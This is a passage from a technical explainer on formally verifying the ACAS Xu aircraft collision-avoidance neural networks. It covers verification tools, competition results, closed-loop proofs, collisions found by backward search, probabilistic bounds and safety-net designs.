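- intruder speed: at least 960 ft per second

and its output condition is

y(clear of conflict) > min[y(weak left), y(weak right), y(strong left), y(strong right)]

where y is the cost the network gives to each advisory. A counterexample would be an input within these bounds for which "clear of conflict" costs no more than any of the four turns.

| Property | Situation | Required output | Networks | Result in 2017 |
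|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder | Cost of "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| 2 | As in property 1 | "Clear of conflict" does not have the highest cost | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 |
| 3 | Close intruder ahead, flying towards the ownship | Some turn | 42 | Proved |
| 4 | Close intruder ahead, flying the same way but slower | Some turn | 42 | Proved |
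| 5 | Intruder within 400 ft, approaching from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 ft away and not ahead | Clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation, any horizontal position | No strong turn | 1 | No answer |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | Violated |
| 9 | Nearby slow intruder, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | 1 | Proved |
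| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 ft away | Clear of conflict | 1 | Proved |

The researchers judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. But the violation of property 8 was a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had already shown the same problem, and the team planned to retrain the network.

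### Why the problem can grow exponentially

The hidden units in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU with the sum z outputs max(0, z), and it is called active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. Once the set of active units is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can check quickly.

A unit may be active for some inputs within the bounds and inactive for others. The program can split the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive, but each additional unit of this kind can double the number of cases. With 300 such units, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

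Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that no clever trick is likely to remove this growth in general, because the problem is NP-complete. Their proof shows that a network can encode any puzzle of a kind called 3-SAT. Such a puzzle consists of clauses like "a or b or not c", and the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy all of them. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the formula

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

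equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, and it needs only one ReLU unit. The sum over n clauses can reach n only if some choice of values satisfies them all. (Extra units keep each input close to 0 or 1.) A fast method for verifying every network would therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast, and all known methods for those take exponential time on the hardest cases. A particular network can still be much easier than the worst case.

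### A network with two units

Suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and two hidden units:

u = max(0, x)
v = max(0, 2x − 1)

Its output is y = 0.2 + u − v, which stands for the cost of "clear of conflict" minus the cost of a turn. The property to prove is that y is always positive, so that the network always advises the turn. Splitting on both units gives four cases:

- u and v both inactive: x is at most 0, and y = 0.2.
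- u active, v inactive: x is between 0 and 0.5, and y = 0.2 + x, which is at least 0.2.
- u and v both active: x is at least 0.5, and y = 0.2 + x − (2x − 1) = 1.2 − x, which is also at least 0.2.
- u inactive, v active: x would have to be at most 0 and at least 0.5, which is impossible.

The property therefore holds, with a margin of 0.2.

Reluplex, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues built, is designed to avoid listing the cases. It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It stores the sum entering each unit and the value leaving it as separate variables, and temporarily allows values that do not match the unit's function. It then corrects these mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after five corrections to that unit have failed to resolve the mismatch.

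Reluplex also tightens the bounds on each variable as it runs, which is enough to solve the example without splitting. For a violation, y must be 0 or less, so v must be at least 0.2 + u, and therefore at least 0.2. That makes v active, so 2x − 1 is at least 0.2 and x is at least 0.6. Then u is active too, and y = 1.2 − x cannot fall below 0.2. This contradicts the requirement that y be 0 or less, so no violation exists.

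On the prototype networks, splitting about a tenth of the units often fixed the state of all the others. Property 3 took 11 minutes per network on average, but property 6 still took 50 hours and about 550,000 splits on a single network. On eight simple test questions with a four-hour limit, the best general-purpose solver answered three, while Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

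### Bounding first, then branching

Most of the leading tools now start by calculating a guaranteed lower limit on the output and split the problem only if that limit is too low to prove the property. In the example, u and v both lie between 0 and 1. The crudest limit combines the lowest u with the highest v, giving y ≥ 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. This limit is too low to prove the property because it combines u = 0 with v = 1, which can never occur together.

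A better limit keeps track of how both units depend on x. Over the whole input range, u is never below the line x/2, and v is never above the line (x + 1)/2. Substituting these gives y ≥ 0.2 + x/2 − (x + 1)/2 = −0.3, which is closer but still negative. The program now splits on u:

- If x is at most 0, both units are inactive and y = 0.2.
- If x is at least 0, then u = x exactly. The sum entering v now lies between −1 and 1, which lowers the line above v to x, so y ≥ 0.2 + x − x = 0.2.

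One split completes the proof. The program α,β-CROWN works this way, adjusting the slopes of the lines to get the tightest limit and using the information from each split in the next calculation. It runs on graphics processors. Other tools enclose the possible outputs in geometric shapes instead of between lines. Some split the input ranges instead of the units, which suits networks with only five inputs.

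### What the competitions show

Researchers have compared these tools every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 problems on the prototype networks. These problems cover properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. The tools had 116 seconds for each problem.

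α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck solved all 186 problems, each proving the property in 139 and finding a counterexample in the other 47. Vibecheck and PyRAT took less than six seconds on each of the first 55 problems. The graphics processors account for some of the improvement since 2017, but faster hardware alone is unlikely to have cut proof times from days to under two minutes. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that calculates bounds but never splits, solved only 92 problems, so splitting still matters.

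The 2017 study had already answered 166 of these problems, with 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples. If those answers were right, the remaining 20 problems yielded 9 proofs and 11 counterexamples, and at least 35 of the 47 violations are of property 2, which the researchers had judged acceptable to violate. The count of 47 is therefore a poor measure of how unsafe the networks are.

The best tools can now easily answer such questions about networks of this size. The 2026 competition added two more sets of 50 ACAS Xu problems in a new format, which can describe relations between several networks or several runs of one network. α,β-CROWN was the only tool to solve all 100.

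### When rounding breaks a proof

A proof about a network usually treats its weights and sums as exact numbers, but computers round them. In single-precision arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, and to 1 if it adds the 1 last. Two processors that add a unit's inputs in different orders can therefore get slightly different costs. The difference hardly matters when a property holds by a margin of 0.2, as in the example, but it could reverse the result when the margin is a millionth.

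The verification program, Reluplex, also rounds numbers, so it measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded a millionth. Katz, Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this increases confidence but does not guarantee a correct result. The "proved" entries from 2017 are therefore very strong evidence but not, strictly speaking, proofs.

This problem has since arisen in practice at the competitions. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They scored the main set of problems twice, counting 62 answers as wrong when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly and 495 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth. Of the 495, 437 came from SobolBox, a tool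 that relies on sampling and does not give rigorous proofs.

The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the bounds. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. This is sensible for a contest, but an aviation authority would need to know which answer holds on the aircraft's processor.

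Tools also have ordinary bugs. On the ACAS Xu problems in 2026, one tool gave three wrong answers and another gave one. A third received 46 penalties, and its developer attributes the poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Even α,β-CROWN, the overall winner in both years, gave one wrong answer on a different set of problems, which had deliberately hidden counterexamples. Two people using Claude Code, an AI programming tool, built Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, in two months.

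Three tools agreed on all 186 problems, so an error there is unlikely, though their methods overlap. It would be safer if each tool wrote out its proof so that a small, separate program could check every step. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Bounding the probability of a violation

A yes-or-no verification result doesn't distinguish a network that violates a property at one extreme point from one that violates it almost everywhere. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate bounds on the probability of a violation when the inputs follow a normal distribution, as sensor errors roughly do.

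Their program divides the input space into boxes and uses linear bounds to sort them into those where the property holds everywhere, those where it fails everywhere, and those that remain undecided. The probability that the property holds is at least the total probability of the boxes where it holds everywhere, and at most 1 minus the total probability of the boxes where it fails everywhere. Suppose a network has a single normally distributed input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the program has shown that the property holds below 1.0 and fails above 1.2. The property then holds with a probability between 84.1% and 88.5%. Dividing the undecided interval into smaller boxes narrows this range.

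Equal boxes would waste effort far from the boundary between success and failure. The program therefore samples points near that boundary, chooses cuts that follow it, and always works next on the undecided box with the highest probability.

The method gave narrower probability ranges than an earlier tool, ProbStar, on all nine prototype networks in the test. For the network with the narrowest range, the method took 47 seconds to find that the probability of meeting the condition was between 98.5% and 100%. For another network, it took about six minutes and the range was 91.3% to 97.9%, so the probability of a violation is between 2.1% and 8.7%. Apart from rounding, these limits are guaranteed for the assumed distribution, whereas random sampling gives only an estimate with a margin of error.

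However, the figures are weak evidence of how safe the networks are. The study calls its condition property 2 but counts an output as unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest cost, while the original property is violated when it has the highest. And a normal distribution may describe sensor noise around one situation, but engineers would need an encounter model to describe how often aircraft meet in each situation.

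### What the ten properties leave out

Property 3 checks that the network still alerts when an intruder is approaching head-on and the aircraft are less than a second from meeting. It does not check whether the network alerted early enough to help. At the speeds the property covers, the gap between the aircraft closes by at least 1,940 ft every second, and a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, would move the ownship only about 20 ft sideways in the time left.

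Most of the properties also cover very little of the input space. Property 7 covers the whole input range of one network, but none of the others covers much more than a thousandth of a network's range, and property 3 covers only about one part in 40 million. A small region can still contain many real encounters, but people chose these regions by hand, and the proofs don't show that they are the ones where the networks are most likely to fail.

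One alternative is to check for robustness, which means that a small change in the inputs never changes the advisory. Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested this around five arbitrary points. At three of them, the network tolerated changes at least twice as large as at the other two. But robustness can't hold everywhere, because at the border between two advisories even the smallest change switches from one to the other. Robustness also doesn't show that the advisory is right, since a network that always advised "clear of conflict" would be perfectly robust.

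The ten properties together also do not rule out collisions. A set of networks could satisfy all ten and still prevent almost no fast head-on collisions if, except in the narrow slow-speed case of property 9, it gave no alert until the intruder was 1,800 ft away. The actual networks are much better, but researchers have found collisions in simulated flights controlled by these networks.

Proving that a network agrees with the table everywhere would be a stronger guarantee, but this is impossible for these networks because they are known to disagree with the table in places. Some designs therefore add another table that overrides the network there. Even a network that agreed completely would reproduce any faults in the original table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues left open whether following the networks' advisories avoids collisions, and suggested combining their method with the safe regions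 of Jeannin and colleagues to find out.

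## Verifying the networks together with the aircraft they steer

Whether a network's advisories prevent collisions depends on the whole encounter, because each advisory changes the situation in which the system chooses the next one. A right turn changes the distance, bearing and relative heading that the network receives a second later. The previous advisory also helps select which of the 45 prototype networks runs. The ten properties that Ladner and colleagues report on each concern a single output, so they do not cover these effects.

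Closed-loop verification covers the network and the moving aircraft together. With five possible advisories every second, one minute allows 5⁶⁰ sequences, or about 10⁴². A proof has to account for every sequence that can occur, which is a tiny fraction of these. Small inaccuracies also build up. If a program encloses the aircraft's possible positions in a slightly oversized region, the extra space may contain positions where the network would give a different advisory, and the program then has to follow that advisory too. After a minute, the region may include collisions that could not happen in a real flight.

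### Following every possible flight forwards

Julian and Kochenderfer, in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, divided the space of possible encounters into small cells. They used the open-source systems VCAS (vertical) and HCAS (horizontal). Their method has four steps:

1. A verification tool finds every advisory that each network could give anywhere in each cell. If part of a cell gets a climb and the rest a descent, the program assumes that both are possible throughout the cell.
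2. The program marks every cell in which an encounter could begin.
3. For each marked cell and each advisory possible there, it calculates bounds on where the aircraft could be one second later, and marks every cell that these bounds touch.
4. It repeats the third step until it marks a cell inside the near mid-air collision (NMAC) zone or until the set of marked cells stops changing.

If the set stops changing without reaching the NMAC zone, computing another second would only mark the same cells again, so no collision is possible, however long the flight lasts.

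In one example VCAS cell, the intruder is 200 to 210 ft above the ownship, and the ownship is climbing at 0 to 2 ft per second. The advisory is to descend, with a downward acceleration of 12.2 ft per second squared. A second later, the intruder is 204.1 to 216.1 ft above. If each cell is 10 ft high, the program marks everything from 200 to 220 ft. The range has doubled in one second and includes heights that the aircraft could not have reached. Smaller cells reduce this error but take longer to check, so the researchers used them mainly where the aircraft are close together.

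| | VCAS | HCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Flies level | Flies straight at 185 ft/s |
| Ownship speed | Not needed | 200 ft/s |
| Cells | 653,600 | 74.1 million |
| Questions for the verification tool | 52.5 million | 14.8 billion |
| Time to answer them | 5.5 CPU-hours | 227 CPU-hours |
| Separation proved | 390 ft vertically | 1,046 ft horizontally |

Both systems passed, but the HCAS proof covers only one pair of speeds. Allowing ten values for each speed would multiply the number of cells by a hundred.

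The VCAS proof tolerated a fair amount of variation in how the pilot flies. Julian and Kochenderfer let the acceleration differ from the assumed value by up to 5 ft per second squared in either direction, and the proof still held, with a separation of 101 ft, but it failed at 6 ft per second squared. For an ordinary climb or descent, the tolerated range includes the quarter-g acceleration that TCAS II assumes. For HCAS, even a slight variation in the turn rates made an NMAC reachable, so the proof failed. The researchers then lowered the penalty for alerts and retrained the networks. The new networks alerted more often, and the proof held when turn rates varied by 0.2 degrees per second.

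A different problem arose when the VCAS pilot could take three seconds to respond. The program found many paths to an NMAC. The network would advise a descent while the pilot was still following an earlier instruction to climb, then reverse the advice once the ownship had passed above the intruder. Blocking a second reversal removed all the NMACs. Engineers tuning ACAS Xa had given a second reversal an infinite penalty for a similar reason.

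The method could not prove HCAS safe with position errors of up to 5% of the range. Many of the enlarged cells allowed both a strong left and a strong right turn, so the analysis had to include endless reversals. The method also could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed. Neither failure shows that a collision would happen, because the marked cells include positions that real aircraft can't reach. But no system can guarantee safety against an intruder that is at least as fast and agile as the ownship and chases it.

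Newer tools follow flexible shapes through the encounter instead of fixed cells. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition between four closed-loop tools with twelve problems, one of which is a VCAS encounter. The tool CORA doesn't support switching between several networks, so its developers wrote a custom algorithm for this problem. The algorithm proved three of the eight cases and found violations in the other five, each in less than a quarter of a second.

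These results are better evidence of the tool's speed than of VCAS's safety. Each case starts from a single vertical speed and a 4 ft range of altitudes, and lasts only ten seconds. The test also counts any altitude difference of less than 100 ft as a failure, even though the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation. No network could have passed four of the five failed cases, because the ownship starts about 130 ft above the intruder and descends so fast that even the strongest acceleration in the model cannot always keep it 100 ft away.

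### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to try to prove that the prototype networks were safe at every speed in their range, up to 1,200 ft per second for both aircraft. They made this as easy as possible by assuming that the sensors are perfect, the ownship follows each advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. If the networks fail under these conditions, neither sensor noise nor a slow pilot can be the cause.

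The method rounds the situation before passing it to the network. With positions rounded to 500 ft squares, for example, an intruder 10,130 ft east and 4,720 ft north of the ownship is entered as 10,250 ft east and 4,750 ft north, the centre of its square. The motion of the aircraft is not rounded. Rounding leaves a finite number of possible inputs, so the program can run the network on each one it needs instead of analysing the network's layers, and the size of the network hardly matters.

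The search begins with every possible collision, which the program divides into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading, last advisory and whether the aircraft are at the same altitude throughout. For each group, it reverses the last second of flight. If the last advisory was a strong right turn, for example, it undoes that turn and calculates exactly where the aircraft were a second earlier. It then runs the networks on those earlier situations and keeps only the ones in which a network would have advised that turn. The program repeats these steps, going back one more second each time.

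A branch of the search ends safely when no earlier situation remains. If it reaches a distance of more than 60,760 ft, where the system is not yet active, the program has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision. It then replays this encounter without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, the original networks have this failure too. Otherwise, the program rounds more finely and searches again.

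Unlike the forward method, this search adds no unreachable positions, so it is much better at finding real failures. It usually took less than a minute to find a collision that also occurred without rounding.

### The collisions it found

The most troubling case is a tail chase. The ownship flies at 114 ft per second (68 knots), and an intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 ft per second (652 knots). Judging by the published starting positions, the intruder would cross behind the ownship and pass about 4,300 ft to its right if neither aircraft turned. Seven seconds into the encounter, the network advises a right turn. It keeps the ownship turning right for 54 seconds, through almost 90 degrees and into the intruder's path, until the aircraft are 254 ft apart.

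In another encounter with a slow ownship and a fast intruder, the network advised a right turn as soon as the intruder came within range, 56 seconds before the collision. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range or adding a "do not turn" advisory. But the direction of the turn looks like the larger fault, because an immediate strong left turn from the same starting point would have left more than 5,000 ft between the aircraft.

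A third collision probably comes from how the network receives the intruder's bearing. The bearing runs from −180 to +180 degrees, and both ends of the scale mean "directly behind". The intruder passed directly behind the aircraft about 17 seconds before the collision, in an encounter lasting 159 seconds. The aircraft had barely moved, but the input jumped from one end of its range to the other, and the advisory changed from weak left to strong right. The HCAS networks in the forward proof avoid this jump because they take the intruder's position as distances ahead and to the side.

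Many of the failures involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to faster speeds. They proved the rounded system safe at 1,000 to 1,200 ft per second (about 590 to 710 knots), which is faster than airliners normally cruise. The proof took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. At 964 ft per second, just below this range, the search found a collision when the original networks were used. The final distance was 498.5 ft, just under the 500 ft limit.

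The proof has two further gaps. It covers the networks only with rounded inputs, so the original networks could still fail at these speeds. It also checks the distance only once a second, and two aircraft closing at 2,400 ft per second could cross the 1,000-ft-wide NMAC zone between checks. Bak and Tran point out that existing techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time, though this would make the sets slightly larger. Neither gap affects the collisions, which they confirmed by running the original networks.

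The method also proved the rounded system safe with the prototype networks at the fixed speeds of the HCAS proof. This took 61 seconds, or at most about two CPU-hours, compared with 227 CPU-hours for HCAS. The prototype networks are larger than the HCAS networks, but the guarantee is weaker because of the rounding.

### Why random simulation finds so few of them

Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations under the same assumptions. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes and were converging, the average was 0.07, or about one collision in 14 batches. Random simulation is less likely to find these collisions because the aircraft must reach the same altitude just as they meet horizontally.

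The simulations also gave a misleading picture of where the danger lies. In same-altitude collisions, the intruder's average speed was 998 ft per second and the ownship's was 133. (The paper's text describes these cases as having slow intruders and fast ownships, but its figures show the reverse.) An engineer might conclude that the system fails only when the intruder is much faster:

| Same-altitude collisions | 150 million random simulations | Backward search |
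|---|---|---|
| Slowest intruder | 928 ft/s | 390 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship | 452 ft/s | 882 ft/s |

The simulations drew every speed and direction with equal probability, so the count of 17 is not a failure rate for real traffic. An encounter model would rarely produce a 68-knot aircraft and a 652-knot aircraft on nearly the same path at the same altitude, which makes the tail chase less urgent, though it is still a fault. Engineers count NMACs that the system causes separately from those it fails to prevent, but only in encounters that their model generates.

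### What the collisions mean for systems in service

The prototype networks imitate an early table rather than the standardised ones, so the collisions are not evidence of a fault in approved equipment. The tests also sent the network's top-ranked advisory straight to the aircraft, whereas ACAS X adds online costs that discourage some changes of advice. ACAS Xu can also advise a climb or descent, which would give the ownship another way to escape a tail chase.

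It isn't clear that compression caused most of the failures. Bak and Tran did not test the original table in the same encounters, so the network may have copied a bad turn from it. The problem with the jump in bearing more likely comes from the network, since −180 and +180 degrees describe the same situation and a table can hold the same values for both.

The easiest way to check this would be to replay the published encounters on the standardised tables, which should take minutes. A collision would be a serious finding. If there were none, that would be reassuring about those encounters, but the tables would still need their own search because a different logic is likely to have different weak points.

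The results are more directly relevant to anyone who wants to fly a network. The prototype networks satisfied most of their published properties, and a later set trained in a similar way had about as few near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in simulation as the table. Neither the property checks nor the simulations would have revealed a system that steers an aircraft from a safe state into a collision.

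### Checking each advisory against a proved safe region

The forward and backward methods both have to calculate the motion of the aircraft while analysing the network. Teuber and colleagues avoided this by reusing the safe regions that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for each advisory. The earlier theorem already accounts for the motion, since it shows that no NMAC can occur if every advisory is issued within its safe region. The network can therefore be checked one decision at a time. In every situation that is still recoverable, it must choose an advisory whose safe region contains that situation.

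For example, when two level aircraft are 20 seconds from meeting and the intruder is 400 ft above the ownship, a network fails the check if it advises a climb at 1,500 ft per minute. If the intruder is more than 361 ft above, that climb could bring the aircraft to nearly the same altitude. The check resembles the open-loop properties, but its required output follows from the physics of flight rather than an engineer's choice of example.

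The safe regions have curved boundaries because the height gained under acceleration grows with the square of time, but most network verifiers accept only straight boundaries. Teuber and colleagues' program, N³V, encloses each curve between straight lines and divides the inputs into pieces on which the same conditions apply. A standard verifier then searches each piece. For one previous advisory, listing every combination of conditions could have produced up to 39 trillion cases, whereas N³V needed about 19,000.

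Straight-line approximations can produce false counterexamples, so N³V checks each one against the exact curves. The check is manageable because the verifier reports counterexamples in regions where the network is linear, so the only unknowns are the few inputs.

The researchers applied N³V to VCAS networks with six hidden layers of 45 units, against an intruder in level flight. They covered altitude differences of up to 8,000 ft, ownship vertical speeds of up to 6,000 ft per minute, and times of 6 to 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation:

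| Previous advisory | Result | Running time | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 hours | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 hours | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.45 hours | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5.18 hours | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.05 hours | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.89 hours | 11,323 |
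| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 3.66 hours | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 4.45 hours | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the ownship is following a climb advisory when the network switches to a descend advisory. The NMAC occurs six seconds later, and a different advisory would have avoided it. Several other counterexamples are also late reversals.

The number of regions is a poor measure of danger because a region can be very small, and a network with more units tends to have more regions. The list of regions is still useful because it covers every failure within the stated range. Engineers can use it to retrain the network or to decide where a backup must take over.

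The two "safe" results show only that when these networks issue an advisory, it doesn't lead to a collision. N³V ignores "clear of conflict", as Jeannin and colleagues' check did, so a network that never alerted would pass every test. Against climbing or descending intruders, a less complete search found failures for these two networks as well.

Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that VCAS was safe is consistent with the six failures because it covered smaller networks and only the situations those networks could bring about from the start of an encounter. Teuber and colleagues tested every recoverable situation, including some that the networks might never let an aircraft enter. Their test is stricter in that respect, and more relevant if an intruder appears late or the pilot has ignored earlier advice. In an encounter that develops normally, some of the 49,428 regions may never matter.

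The safe-region proof treats the network's arithmetic as exact. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) extend the method to cover limited errors in sensing, carrying out commands and calculation. They model the problem as a game in which one player controls the aircraft and the other introduces errors within a fixed limit. If the controller keeps the aircraft safe whatever the other player does, existing tools can choose how many digits each calculation needs to keep its rounding error within that limit. The proof then applies to the version of the network that would run on the processor, which answers one of the main objections to earlier network proofs. The case studies come from cars and aircraft.

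### Bounding the probability of a collision

When researchers allow the aircraft to fly in more varied ways, some sequence of manoeuvres, however unlikely, will almost always end in a collision, so a yes-or-no proof of safety fails. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) therefore calculates an upper limit on the probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

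They divided the inputs of VCAS networks into cells and used a verification tool to find the possible advisories in each, much as in the forward method. They then worked backwards in time with the rule

P(c) = maxₐ Σᵢ pᵢ · max P(c′)

Here P(c) is the limit for cell c, and the first maximum runs over all advisories that the network could give there. Each pᵢ is the probability of one possible combination of accelerations. The second maximum runs over the cells c′ that the aircraft could reach with those accelerations. Because both maxima take the worst case, the result is never too low.

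Suppose a descent advisory can lead to three accelerations with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the worst cells the aircraft could reach under each have NMAC probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10. The upper bound on the NMAC probability for the descent advisory is then 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.031. If the network might instead give no advisory somewhere in the cell, and the bound for that is 0.05, the whole cell is assigned the larger bound, 0.05.

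Large cells make the limit useless. In a test with an intruder descending at 90 ft per second, the first division into cells gave a limit of 100%. The program then split the cells whose possible outcomes differed greatly in danger, which lowered the limit to about 3%. This took 12 million cells, whereas making every cell as small as the smallest would have taken 236 million.

For the full model, the probability of an NMAC is below 6.05% from any starting situation 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. The limit is highest when both aircraft are descending steeply and the ownship is about 660 ft above the intruder and catching up with it. When both aircraft start in level flight, the probability is below 4.73%. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores.

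These figures are not comparable with risk ratios, because they describe the worst starting situation instead of typical traffic and assume a poor pilot. During an advisory, the pilot responds one second late and has a 20% chance each second of accelerating in the wrong direction. The figures also differ from those Li and colleagues calculated for the prototype networks, which are probabilities of one wrong output rather than of a collision at the end of an encounter.

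Katz and colleagues ran a similar calculation on the table that the networks imitate and found only slightly lower probabilities. Compressing the table into networks therefore seems to add little to the risk in this model, most of which seems to come from the table's own logic and the unreliable pilot. The method also exposed an error in the bounds the team had used to generate the networks. They say this error would otherwise have been easy to overlook.

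## Building the system so that a network error cannot pass

When a proof attempt finds bad advisories, engineers can retrain the network and check it again, but the new network may fail too. They can instead assume that the network will sometimes be wrong and design the rest of the system to contain its errors. Most such designs either store corrections for the network's mistakes or check its advisories in flight. A more cautious design keeps a simple hand-written rule in charge and lets the computer adjust only one of the rule's settings.

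### Rounding the inputs

Bak and Tran rounded the inputs in their collision search so that a program could run the network on each rounded input. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) had already proposed that the onboard system itself round each input to the nearest point on the table's grid.

They tested the idea on an extended version of HCAS with four possible speeds for each aircraft. Its grid has 860,672 points for one previous advisory and one value of the time to loss of vertical separation. ReluVal, a conventional verification program, took 171 seconds to check property 9 on the larger of two networks. Running that network on the whole grid took 0.9 seconds, and the results can also be used to check any other property of this kind. If engineers run the check on the type of processor used in the aircraft, the results also include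 that processor's arithmetic errors, which proofs with exact numbers leave out.

Rounding adds about 2% to the network's running time. It also prevents the network from responding to differences smaller than the grid spacing, though Bak and Tran expect this to degrade performance only slightly in most cases.

Rounding makes the errors countable but doesn't correct them. Jia and Rinard's larger network disagreed with the table at 1.5% of the grid points, or about 12,600.

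### Storing what the network gets wrong

A safety net is a small table that holds the correct advisory for situations where the network may be wrong. Every second, the system looks up the current situation in the safety net. If it finds an entry, it uses the stored advisory; otherwise, it runs the network.

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, built a safety net for the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu. They divided the inputs into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points of the table. A box passes if every advisory the network could give inside it is also the table's advisory at one of the corners. A fast program that calculates bounds settled most boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower, more exact solvers took another 48 to 63 hours on the rest. The safety net stores the table's entries for every box that fails.

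This check covers the continuous space between grid points, but it is less strict in boxes whose corners have different advisories. If the table advises a strong left turn at one corner and a strong right at another, the network may give either one anywhere in the box, so it could pass with the border between left and right in the wrong place. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives a single advisory, and the network has to match it exactly.

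The study also covers only a small part of the ACAS Xu logic. It fixes the time to loss of vertical separation at zero, the ownship's speed at 438 ft per second and the intruder's at 414, which leaves 304,000 boxes. Damour and colleagues argue that these speeds are usually the worst case because the table's decisions are similar for slower aircraft. Bak and Tran's later results cast doubt on relying on this argument for safety, since many of the collisions they found involved a slow ownship and a much faster intruder.

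The networks agreed with the table in about 95% of cases. That average is misleadingly high, because at ranges above 10,000 ft about 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict". Agreement fell at shorter ranges, where the choice of advisory matters most.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, report that the most compact of the 2021 designs needs 122 MB for the networks and 162 kB for the stored boxes. The 122 MB figure is probably a mistake. A network with six hidden layers of 50 units has about 13,300 weights and takes up 53 kB, so 122 MB would hold about 2,300 such networks. Damour and colleagues describe the stored boxes as about an order of magnitude smaller than the networks, which would put the networks at one or two megabytes.

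### Checking every grid point

Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for all of HCAS and VCAS and released the code. They ran each network on every grid point and stored the points where its advisory was wrong, rather than proving facts about boxes. Each network only has to memorise a finite, completely known table, so the researchers trained and tested the networks on the same data, which would normally be a serious error.

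Among the many network shapes tested, each trained five times, those with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 units gave the best results. Larger networks represented the table no more accurately, and their results varied more between training runs. Training the final designs took 77 hours for HCAS and 269 hours for VCAS.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
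| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(A MiB is 1,048,576 bytes, slightly more than a megabyte.)

The 40 HCAS networks have errors at 0.35% of their 2.15 million total grid points, so they need about 7,500 stored corrections. At about 210 bytes each, these take up roughly 1.5 MiB. VCAS has errors at 2.23% of 36.5 million points, so it needs about 814,000 corrections of about 280 bytes each.

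Most of those bytes are overhead from the search structure used to find entries quickly. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format using 17 bytes per entry would shrink the VCAS system to about 20 MiB. A few weak networks may also account for much of the VCAS total, because in the earlier trials a typical VCAS network made far fewer errors than a typical HCAS one. Both systems are fast enough, producing an advisory in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on an ordinary processor.

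### Whether the network saves any space

Christensen and colleagues report that their safety nets make the stored logic nearly a thousand times smaller for HCAS and more than ten times smaller for VCAS. Their baseline is the 4 GiB they give for a full ACAS X table, which covers many more situations than either system. The systems' own tables take up only 40.6 MB for HCAS and 1.22 GB for VCAS, according to *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Compared with those tables, the savings are about eightfold for HCAS and fivefold for VCAS.

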